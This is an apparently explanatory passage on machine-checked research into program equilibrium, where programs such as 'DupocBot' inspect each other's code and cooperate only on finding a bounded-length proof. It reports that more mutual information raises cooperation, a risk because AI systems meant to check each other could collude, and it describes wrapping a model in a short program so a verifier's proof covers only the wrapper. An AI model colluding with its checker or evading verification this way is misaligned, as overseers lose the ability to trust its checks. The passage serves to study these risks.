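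Duclaux and colleagues believe theirs is the first machine-checked treatment of such programs with limits on proof length. Where a result depends on an unsolved question about how long a proof must be, the Lean theorem states that dependence explicitly. They also study programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, more information led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and under the replicator equation. They see this as a potential danger because two AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use the information to collude.

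DupocBot works because its code is short and its decision rule is explicit. Companies usually let others query a language model without giving them its weights. Even with the weights, DupocBot would have to prove, like any other verifier, that billions of numbers lead to cooperation in this situation, and its proof would have to fit within the permitted length. If it found no proof, it would defect, even against a model that would have cooperated.

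The model's owner could get around this by moving the decision into a short program that cooperates with DupocBot whatever the model recommends. DupocBot could then find a proof and cooperate. But the proof would cover only the short program, and the model could still recommend defecting every time.
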